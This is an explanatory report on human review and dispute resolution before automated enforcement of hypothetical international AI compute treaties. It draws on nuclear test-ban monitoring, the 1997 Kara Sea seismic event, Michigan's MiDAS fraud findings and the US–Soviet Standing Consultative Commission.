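# Human Review and Dispute Resolution Before Automated Enforcement of AI Treaties

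## From machine alarm to penalty: what the review layer is

Governments that agree to limit advanced AI will want to know when one of them breaks the agreement. Machines could do much of the monitoring by counting chips, metering electricity and adding up how much computing a data centre has done. An alarm is a signal from one of these systems that someone may have crossed a limit in the agreement, and it is only evidence. The review layer is everything people do between the alarm and a penalty, from the first look at the data to a formal ruling.

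No AI treaty with automated enforcement exists, so there is no direct evidence of how a review layer performs in one. The available evidence comes from older agreements on missiles, chemical weapons, trade and Iran's nuclear programme, from calculations, and from non-binding draft texts.

### What an agreement might limit

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips, which process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the model as they go. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips perform. An agreement could forbid runs above a set number of FLOP, or allow them only on conditions. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a milder agreement between the United States and China, in which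 each side must declare any run above a threshold in advance and let monitors follow it. This would give each government warning of what the other is building without limiting the size of training runs.

Computation appeals to treaty designers because large training runs are hard to hide. They need chips, power and coordination, and they can leave evidence before the model is complete. But computation is an imperfect stand-in for what governments worry about. Better algorithms let a smaller run reach the same ability, and Daley adds that models that do more computing while answering a question can gain abilities without a new training run.

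A limit on declared runs means little if a state can hide chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, therefore gives verifiers two tasks. They must check that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing, whether inside known data centres or in hidden clusters of chips. The paper covers only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The same checks could support other rules, such as requiring developers to test a model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely.

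### How machines would watch

The simplest instrument is a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to fill it, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Newer chips could report their own location. Servers around the world would send the chip a signal, and the delay before it answers would limit how far it can be from each server. The weak point is the secret cryptographic key the chip uses to prove its identity, since anyone who extracts it can fake the location.

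To learn what a chip is doing, and not just where it is, Baker and colleagues look to security features inside the chip that log traces of its activity, taps on the cables between chips, and external sensors that measure things like power use. They add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, and argue that a full version of any of these six approaches could verify compliance by itself.

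Scher and Thiergart's term for combining the readings is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Verifiers test the entries, perhaps by re-running part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Some invented figures show how this could produce an alarm. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. One chip-hour then yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a run at the limit takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over ninety days. If verifiers can confirm 18 million of them, the remaining 3.6 million would cover only about half of a forbidden run, and the system raises no alarm. If they can confirm only 13 million, the remaining 8.6 million would be enough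 for a full run, and the system raises an alarm.

That alarm shows that a forbidden run was possible, but not that anyone carried one out. The absence of an alarm does not rule out a run either, because two data centres with 3.6 million unexplained hours each could split one between them and together pass the limit. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think monitors may need to watch even fairly small sites.

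Most of the equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, though physical inspection could begin immediately. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that states could probably get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until that research made substantial progress.

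### Detection, enforcement and the decision between them

Automated enforcement means that hardware or software carries out a penalty under a preset rule. For example, a chip could be built to run only while it holds a valid operating licence, a signed digital permission that expires after thirty days. The treaty's governing body issues a new licence every month. If an alarm is open against the data centre, no renewal arrives, and the chips stop on the thirty-first day without anyone having to seize equipment or persuade a parliament to vote for sanctions.

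Automated detection and automated enforcement are separate steps. In the first, the monitoring system registers that chip-hours are unaccounted for. In the second, the chips stop. Between them comes a decision about whether the missing hours amount to a violation and whether the violation warrants this penalty. A treaty can automate detection and enforcement and still leave that decision to people. In the licence example, the rules determine whether it does. They could let the software withhold renewal whenever an alarm is open, or only after an authorised body has ruled against the state, and the chips would be the same in either case.

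Hardware proposals blur the distinction further because one device can do both jobs. Scher and Thiergart discuss the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a design that pairs an AI chip with a secure processor. The processor could support detection by saving snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and enforcement by controlling which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. The design may also include an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering, so a sensor reading could cause an irreversible loss with no human involved. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

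### The path from alarm to penalty

A full review runs in this order:

alarm → first check → consultation → inspection → finding → penalty

In the case of the data centre with 8.6 million unexplained chip-hours, technical staff first check the alarm quickly and either dismiss it or pass it on. They might find a faulty power meter, or a maintenance shutdown that the operator entered under the wrong dates. If the hours are still unaccounted for, consultation follows, in which the suspected state can explain them privately before anyone accuses it in public. Its explanation may be true but awkward to prove. Daley points out that a single cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a state that attributes the hours to classified work will not want to reveal it.

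Another party can then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The inspectors send their report to an authorised body, which issues a finding, a formal decision on whether a violation occurred. A finding of violation can lead to a penalty, which a machine may carry out.

Daley's model agreement covers the early steps from alarm to penalty. A jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring, and requests access when the evidence suggests non-compliance. The parties agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. Baker and colleagues note that if a state turns the inspectors away, the other parties could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach.

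An interim freeze is a temporary, reversible halt to the suspected activity during review, and it can come at any point on the path. It is not a penalty, although its effect on the owner of 10,000 idle chips may be similar. The treaty also needs a default rule for what happens if the reviewers don't reach a decision in time. This rule matters a great deal when licences can expire during a review. If a licence runs for thirty days and the review takes ninety, the default alone determines whether the chips keep running for the other two months.

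### For and against a direct penalty

The argument for letting the penalty follow the alarm directly is mainly about time. Once a training run has finished, its developer can copy the model and move it anywhere, so a slow review may reach the correct ruling too late to prevent anything. Daley writes that a system which detects the run only at that stage "provides information, not a warning". A powerful state can also pressure reviewers or prolong the talks until its run is over, but it has nobody to pressure if the rule is already built into the chips. A certain penalty might also deter better than one that depends on a vote. Daley's own answer to the timing problem, however, keeps people involved. It combines monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process, and gradually escalating consequences, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

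People who want a human decision between the alarm and the penalty worry first about error, since a preset rule will penalize a state for a broken meter as readily as for cheating. Accurate readings can also be ambiguous. In the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over how many on-site inspections would settle the doubtful cases. Washington asked for seven a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. They never agreed on a number, which is partly why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. Daley reads both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than as scientific findings. Better instruments reduce the doubt, but somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable.

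Automated enforcement could also cause escalation. If chips that run part of a rival's military or intelligence work stop without warning, its government may suspect sabotage before it thinks of a treaty clause. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that other states could misread malfunctioning AI systems as deliberate attacks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her warning concerns AI systems in general, and an enforcement system that mistakenly shut down another country's chips would be a serious example.

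Human review has its own weakness, because a suspected state could use honest doubt to keep a review from ever reaching a finding. Opponents of a comprehensive nuclear test ban used doubt in much the same way. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity does muffle the seismic signal, and Daley recounts that opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, then insisted that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled the treaty out.

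### The position in December 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force, and the United States and China are still only talking. After Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which would end a two-year gap in formal talks on AI risk. In September they added a communication channel for AI incidents and planned the dialogue's next round for November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House agree on those points, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would count as an incident. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

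Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. Bessent said the leaders also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle concerns the use of force and does not cover enforcement of an AI agreement. It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

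Heads of AI companies have called for a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the evaluators as the key to verifying any such commitment and acknowledges that checking compliance between states will be difficult. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but doubted that the industry should police itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In it, Amodei rejects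 a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

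## How often alarms are wrong, and what a first human check corrects

Even an accurate monitoring system will raise mostly false alarms if it makes many checks and violations are rare. The calculations below use invented figures to show how errors at each step combine.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a treaty covers 2,000 clusters of AI chips and software checks each cluster once a day, which makes 730,000 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, there are 73 false alarms a year, or one every five days. Suppose also that two real violations happen each year and the software catches 90% of them, raising one alarm for each. An average year then brings 1.8 true alarms and 73 false ones, so any given alarm has about a 2.4% chance of being right.

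A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is the chance that an innocent cluster sets off an alarm on a given day. It is easily mistaken for the chance that an alarm is false, which also depends on how many innocent clusters there are to check. A treaty that penalised states on the alarm alone would punish about forty innocent operators for each guilty one.

In a hypothetical two-stage review, technical staff first pass on 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones. An inspection then confirms 95% of the remaining true cases and clears 99% of the remaining false ones.

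| Stage | True cases left per year | False cases left per year | Share of cases that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.80 | 73 | 2.4% |
| After the first check | 1.62 | 3.65 | 31% |
| After the inspection | 1.54 | 0.04 | 98% |

The first check cuts the inspectors' caseload from about 75 a year to about five, few enough that they can visit each site properly. It falls far short of establishing who is guilty, since more than two-thirds of the cases it passes on are still false alarms.

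The checks that add certainty also lose some real violations. In an average year, only about 1.5 of the two violations are confirmed after all three steps. The software misses 0.2 of a violation, the staff wrongly dismiss another 0.18, and the inspectors wrongly clear 0.08. Adding more steps would lose more. A review that looks only at alarms also cannot recover violations that never triggered one.

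These results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to predict. Scher and Thiergart expect it will be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outside readings, such as power use, when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the monitors. They think temporary access to the code would help by giving the monitors correctly labelled examples to learn from. A rate of 1 in 100 would produce 7,300 false alarms a year. At 1 in a million, there would be fewer than one a year, and 71% of alarms would be correct before any human check.

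### When every step relies on the same data

The rise from 2.4% to 98% comes from multiplying two ratios, which is valid only if a mistake at one step doesn't make the same mistake more likely at the next. That assumption may well be false. A true alarm is 18 times as likely as a false one to pass the first check (90% against 5%) and 95 times as likely to pass the inspection (95% against 1%). Multiplying the two gives a factor of 1,710, which turns odds of about 1 to 41 into odds of about 42 to 1.

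Suppose that a tenth of the false alarms come from errors in the chip register. For example, a manufacturer lists a shipment twice, so the register includes chips that do not exist. The software can't account for their hours and raises an alarm. Staff check the register and find the chips listed. Inspectors then count the racks, find fewer chips than the register lists, and conclude that somebody has moved the missing chips to a secret site. If those 7.3 false alarms pass every step in this way, the share of final cases that are true falls from 98% to 17%. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred has such a cause, the share falls to 67%.

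Three reviewers can catch few more errors than one if they all trust the same register. A cheating state could also exploit this, because if the first reviewer accepts a forged log, the others may too.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 31% or 98% is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, *B* the benefit of penalising a guilty state, and *C* the cost of penalising an innocent one. A penalty has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger when

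*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is 50% if a wrongful penalty does as much harm as a rightful one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm.

In the invented treaty, penalising on the alarm alone is justified only if a rightful penalty does more than 40 times as much good as a wrongful one does harm. Someone who thinks a forbidden training run could end in catastrophe might accept that ratio. After the first check, the good needs to be a little over twice the harm. After the inspection, a penalty is justified even if a wrongful one does 40 times as much harm as a rightful one does good.

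The same rule explains why a treaty can respond to weak evidence with mild measures. Asking an innocent operator to explain a power reading does almost no harm, so a 2.4% chance of guilt is enough to justify asking. An interim freeze would do an innocent operator more harm, though usually less than a permanent penalty, so the chance of guilt needed to justify it should fall between those needed for a question and a permanent penalty.

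The formula doesn't determine *B* and *C*, and governments will disagree about them. The harm from a wrongful penalty falls mostly on the accused state, while the other parties share the benefit of a rightful one. A government with many data centres will therefore tend to want a higher threshold than a government with few. The rule also depends on reviewers estimating *p* honestly and reporting it. If they report only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", the deciding body can't compare their estimate with the threshold.

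### How the test-ban network checks its own software

The closest working example of machine monitoring with human review is the network built to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, because nine states that must ratify it have not yet done so. But 307 of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are already operating, according to a February statement by CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna. They measure seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material.

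The stations send their readings to the organisation's International Data Centre. Software there picks out signals at each station, labels the type of wave, and groups signals from several stations that could have come from one source. Each group becomes an "event" with an estimated time, place and size. The centre issues three successive automatic lists, one, four and six hours after the data arrive (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*).

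*Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts then work through the last of these lists. They first reject bogus events and correct the details of real ones, then scan the recordings for events the software missed. The centre publishes its reviewed bulletin after further checks for quality and consistency.

Analysts change the automatic lists a great deal. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared 587,407 events from the first automatic list, covering October 2013 to November 2023, with the bulletin that analysts had reviewed, and found no match for 58% of them. The last automatic list is better, but analysts still reject about 43% of its events, according to Tibi, Encarnacao and colleagues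 in *The Iterative Processing Framework*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

Estimates of how much the analysts add vary with the method. Wang and colleagues counted 167,966 events that analysts added between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day. These made up 27% of the analysts' bulletin, or 36% when the team matched the two lists with different software. The conference abstract for the same talk gives about 20%. More recently, Ali and Alamneh estimated in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that scanning contributes about 17% of the final bulletin. Most of the missed events are small, but Wang and colleagues traced one of magnitude 4.4 in South America that eight seismic stations had detected. The software put it on the first list, then dropped it from the next two.

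Some false events arise because the software ignores stations that recorded nothing when it groups signals. Cohen and colleagues explain that an analyst also asks whether any of those stations should have detected an event of that size in that place. If one should have, the event is probably a coincidence of unrelated signals. The analyst's check is useful because it adds evidence that the software left out.

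An event on the list means only that something shook the ground or made a noise, and nearly all the real ones are earthquakes or other non-nuclear events, so these rejection rates are not false-alarm rates for nuclear tests. Software later applies agreed criteria to the reviewed events to separate out possible explosions. Drawing on 25 years of statistics, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect the criteria to mark 32% of events as natural or non-nuclear and fail to rule out 14%. They expect another 19% to have too little data and 35% to be too small to consider, so a lot of doubt remains even after competent people have corrected the list.

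The data centre leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the states. Under the protocol in CTBTO (2023), the organisation's edition of the treaty text, the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event".

Under that arrangement, technical staff in a dispute this year could say how little the data established but had no means of collecting more. In February the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A US official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. CTBTO's monitoring network had detected two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart. CTBTO said that both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test, and that it could not establish the cause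 with confidence from this data alone. The treaty provides ways to investigate further, but states can use them only once it is in force.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

Human review can also make an alarm worse. On 16 August 1997, a small seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test ban the year before. About an hour after the event, computers at the data centre's prototype in Arlington, Virginia, placed the source at sea, more than 60 miles from the islands. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a front-page story in The Washington Post, reconstructed what happened next.

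US intelligence already had reason for suspicion. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into holes at the site and cables leading away from them, and one analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for preparations before past tests. On 18 August the CIA convened about ten specialists from several agencies. They discarded the signals from the stations in Russia and Sweden because they judged that the sensors were not properly calibrated. Using data from the remaining stations, they concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site.

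The alert to policymakers left out even that qualification. It placed the event at the test site and, through an error officials could not explain, gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a complaint. On 27 August the administration released a statement describing an event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range.

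By then Washington had better evidence. Norwegian scientists had told the Pentagon on 21 August that they were confident the event was offshore. The nearest station in the network was out of service on the day of the event, so seismologists turned to stations outside it. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared a recording from northern Finland with one that the same station had made of a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The gap between the arrivals of the two main kinds of seismic wave was about eight seconds longer in 1997, which by itself ruled out the test site as the source. They also argued that the relative strength of the waves was typical of an earthquake.

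NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), a report from the Norwegian seismic research centre, was more cautious. Its scientists and a Russian team on the Kola Peninsula located the event separately and got consistent results, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. They also found a smaller event from the same place about four hours later, which looked like an aftershock. But they judged the balance of the waves inconclusive and reached no firm conclusion about the cause. The report's introduction also says that early analysis at the data centre allowed for a location on land. This fits poorly with a later passage, which puts the automatic location only a few tens of kilometres from NORSAR's best estimate.

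The government took much longer to withdraw the accusation than to make it. In early September the CIA's committee accepted that the event had happened at sea and was unrelated to the activity on the islands. But in October a National Security Council official was still telling Smith that it was "more likely than not explosive". The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), released on 4 November, gave an outside panel's view that the event "was not nuclear", but the panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that the government had taken more than two months to rule out a nuclear test.

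The automatic location was good from the start, and people made the serious errors. They also had satellite photographs, which showed activity on the islands but not where the seismic waves came from. They seem to have used the photographs to interpret the ambiguous signals and then counted the two as agreeing. Such coincidences will recur. Smith reported that the full network would have to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year, and some will happen near a test site on a busy day. An AI monitoring system would face the same problem whenever a faulty meter coincided with, say, an unexplained delivery of chips.

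### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used something close to automated enforcement, a system called MiDAS that identified fraud in benefit claims and assessed penalties. Most cases were fully automated. In the others, MiDAS started the case and an investigator then reviewed it or took further action. The state later re-examined both groups, which allows a rare comparison.

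Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. These totals leave out cases that people had already appealed. The 93% figure that often appears in accounts of the scandal comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

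The error rate was much lower when a person was involved, but close to 10,000 of the findings that investigators had handled were still overturned. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim statement from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, gives the main reason. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a whole quarter.

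Averaging can create a false accusation. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight, the wages average $500 a week over the thirteen weeks, and the claimant appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who looks at the average will find the same apparent fraud that the software flagged. A weekly breakdown from the employer would correct the error, and a conversation with the claimant might too. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.

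The two groups in this comparison may have differed from the start, because the state did not assign cases to investigators at random. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Under a treaty, a penalty may depend on roughly the same distinction, between a country that broke a limit by accident and one that set out to cheat.

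*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost homes to foreclosure and had wages and tax refunds seized. When they challenged the accusations against them, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The state had acted as if *C* in the threshold rule were close to zero.

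Automation bias is people's tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It may have played a part in Michigan, but the reversal figures can't show that, because an investigator who defers to the software will approve the same false findings as one who reasons carefully from the same misleading wage data. Better training might help reviewers who defer too readily, but it will do little for those whose only evidence is wrong. A treaty body could test its own staff for deference by slipping in alarms it knows are false and counting how many they dismiss.

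### What makes a check real

Independent data matters most in a first check. Test-ban analysts look at the stations that detected nothing, and the seismologists of 1997 found recordings from outside the official network. Michigan's investigators often had only the average that had produced the accusation. For AI, Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification that they consider largely independent, so one could be used to check another. If an alarm comes from a power meter, looking at the power readings again would add very little, so the first check could use the taps on the cables between chips, or interviews with the people who run the data centre.

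Reviewers also need time, and how much depends on how fast they can get the other data. In 1997 the CIA's committee produced what one official called a "fast answer" within about two days. The Norwegian team noted that most of the extra recordings were in principle available almost at once, but nobody had set up a way to retrieve them quickly, and data from one useful Russian station took weeks to arrive. A treaty could avoid some of that delay by arranging access beforehand, so that reviewers have new data to examine during a first check lasting a few days.

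Finally, the staff need the power to dismiss an alarm and have that decision followed. Test-ban analysts routinely reject close to half of the events on the last automatic list. In 1997, by contrast, the data centre had the location right but had no say over how the US government described the event. Its director was due to present the analysis at a scientific meeting that September, but defence officials withdrew permission. Paul Richards, one of the seismologists who studied the event, complained to Smith that "there was no effort to retract" the mistake. Once a government has publicly accused another, withdrawing the accusation means admitting an error, so the power to dismiss an alarm is most useful before the accusation is made public.

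### Whether an AI system should do the first check

Software could do some of this work, and in seismology it already does, usually on the argument that it reduces analysts' workload. Tibi and colleagues report that the share of events analysts had to add by hand grew from about 10% in 2001 to about 30% in 2017, and they expected the burden to rise as more stations opened. They built software that re-examines weak events and searches for missed ones. On two weeks of data from 2010, it found about 6% more real events than the human-reviewed bulletin contained. About one in ten of the events it proposed was false, while the bulletin had no false events.

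Another program, NET-VISA, weighs the probability that each station would detect or miss a given event. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that it misses 60% fewer events than the older software. The data centre's analysts can now click a button to have NET-VISA suggest events they may have overlooked. Ali and Alamneh recommend building it into the automatic processing as well.

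It is much safer for a program to suggest events than to dismiss them, because a person checks each suggestion and can reject it. Cohen and colleagues trained several programs for the harder task of dismissing false events while keeping 95% of the real ones, and the best rejected 72% of the false events. In a batch of 1,000 automatic events with the usual mix of real and false ones, that program would remove about 420 false events and 21 real ones. This would save an analyst a lot of time, but nobody would know which of the removed events were real.

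That loss may be tolerable for earthquakes, but a state trying to evade a treaty could study the program and arrange for its test to be among the 21. As one precaution, Cohen and colleagues didn't let their programs screen events directly by location, even though location helps predict which events are real. If a program tended to dismiss events from a certain region, a cheat could learn to test there. Similarly, if a program used in an AI agreement had learned to dismiss alarms from university clusters, a cheat could use those clusters.

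Another objection is fairness to the accused. In September 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would develop an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection regime. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could be useful but should only generate leads for human analysts, never verdicts. Under its proposal, a flagged state would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing. The article also warns that the system would flag open countries too often, because they publish more material for it to analyse. Of 113 states that filed reports under the convention, 74 kept them restricted. An AI reviewer that learned from public records would likewise find more to question in a country that publishes its data-centre permits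 than in one that doesn't.

The best argument against human review is secrecy, because a state may refuse to show foreign officials the classified work that explains its missing chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine sensitive material and report only whether the state had complied, though they say this depends on the technology developing favourably. Daley warns that analysis good enough to detect a forbidden run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing bottlenecks. He wants the inspected state to be able to verify what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. Whether an AI reviewer would expose fewer secrets or more depends largely on whether anyone can build that safeguard, which Daley regards as unproven against a determined state.

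If the programs that raise and review the alarms were trained on the same data, the reviewing program may repeat the first one's mistakes, and the calculation that gave 17% applies again. Replacing the reviewing program with a person does not fix this if the person sees only the machine's evidence.

The need for software to handle alarms depends on how many there are. At 73 a year, a small staff could read every one, so there would be little reason to let software close a case. At 7,300 a year, or twenty a day, the parties would probably need software to sort them. They could still limit it to ranking the alarms and proposing explanations, while people examined the serious ones and a random sample of the rest.

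## Private consultation: the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission

When technical staff can't explain an alarm from the data they have, the obvious next step is to ask the government they suspect. The United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent private forum for such questions, the Standing Consultative Commission. It dealt with a series of small disputes about missile silos and radars in the 1970s, but made no headway on a large one in the 1980s.

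### How the commission worked

In May 1972 the two governments signed the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither provided for inspectors on the ground. Each side watched the other with satellites and other intelligence equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

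Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up the commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission could also discuss amendments and work out how to dismantle weapons. Neither government was required to provide information to reassure the other. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (December 1972), each side had a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff they needed. The commission was to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

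Most of what is public about the early years comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified transcript of a secret hearing. The committee printed it with a July 1979 State Department report that goes through the disputes one at a time. The government was then trying to persuade the Senate to approve a second agreement, SALT II, so it had reason to present the record favourably.

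The commission's regulations, which the committee also printed, kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner until 1976, told the senators that this rule did not give either commissioner a veto over governments. Washington could still publish the proceedings if it thought that served its interests.

The commission could not issue a finding or impose a penalty. Each side had one commissioner. The two took turns presiding, and nobody could break a tie. If talks failed, the complaining government could tolerate the problem, apply pressure elsewhere or leave the treaty.

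On the American side, intelligence analysts first noticed something odd. A committee of officials compared it with the treaty text and advised on whether to raise it, and the president decided. This initial review stopped some alarms. In 1975 analysts investigated signs that Soviet lasers might be blinding American satellites. They concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter in the commission.

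Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, wanted officials to avoid trivial questions and any that would reveal how the United States got its information. Graybeal worried that Soviet officials could use the talks to find out how much American intelligence could detect.

The commission spent only a small fraction of its time on compliance disputes and most of the rest on carrying out the agreements. Buchheim said the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of complaints from each side. One Soviet complaint concerned 177 American launchers for obsolete missiles, all out of use since 1966. Graybeal thought the complaint was partly score-keeping. The United States described the launchers' condition, and the discussion ended in mid-1975.

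### Silos, covers and radars in the 1970s

In 1973 American intelligence saw the Soviet Union building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. The Interim Agreement banned work on additional launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos would have violated it if they were meant to hold missiles. The Soviet Union said they were hardened posts for controlling launches. The two sides discussed them again in 1975 and 1976 while the United States gathered more intelligence. In early 1977 the United States accepted the explanation and closed the question, though it kept watching the sites.

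The Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work to keep the weather out. The crews had long used small shelters, but in 1973 they began to use much larger ones of about 2,700 square feet, with between four and twelve in place at any time. Soviet officials said these looked like deliberate concealment. The United States denied it, but cut the shelters' size by almost half in early 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use covers that impeded monitoring. Soviet officials said the smaller shelters still impeded it. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on such covers into SALT II. The United States had a similar complaint in 1977, when the Soviet Union stretched a large net over a test silo. The Soviet Union argued that the agreement didn't apply to the work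 underneath, but then took the net down.

The clearest breach was the Soviet Union's late dismantling of old missile launchers. The Interim Agreement let it put more missiles on submarines if it scrapped older launchers. In 1974 the commission worked out detailed steps for scrapping them, with a deadline of four months after the new submarine began its sea trials. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had missed the deadline on 41 of the 51 launchers it had to dismantle. American officials had decided to raise this, but the Soviet side admitted it first. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until it had. According to the State Department's 1979 compliance report, the Soviet Union met both conditions.

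The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* gives a less clear-cut account. Of the 67 launchers due to be dismantled by early October 1976, analysts could count at least 39 as fully dismantled and another 20 as essentially dismantled, with some equipment remaining. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless a launcher counts as dismantled once it can no longer fire. Graybeal called the missed deadline a clear violation of the procedures, the only one he knew of, but he did not believe the Soviet Union had ever had too many working launchers.

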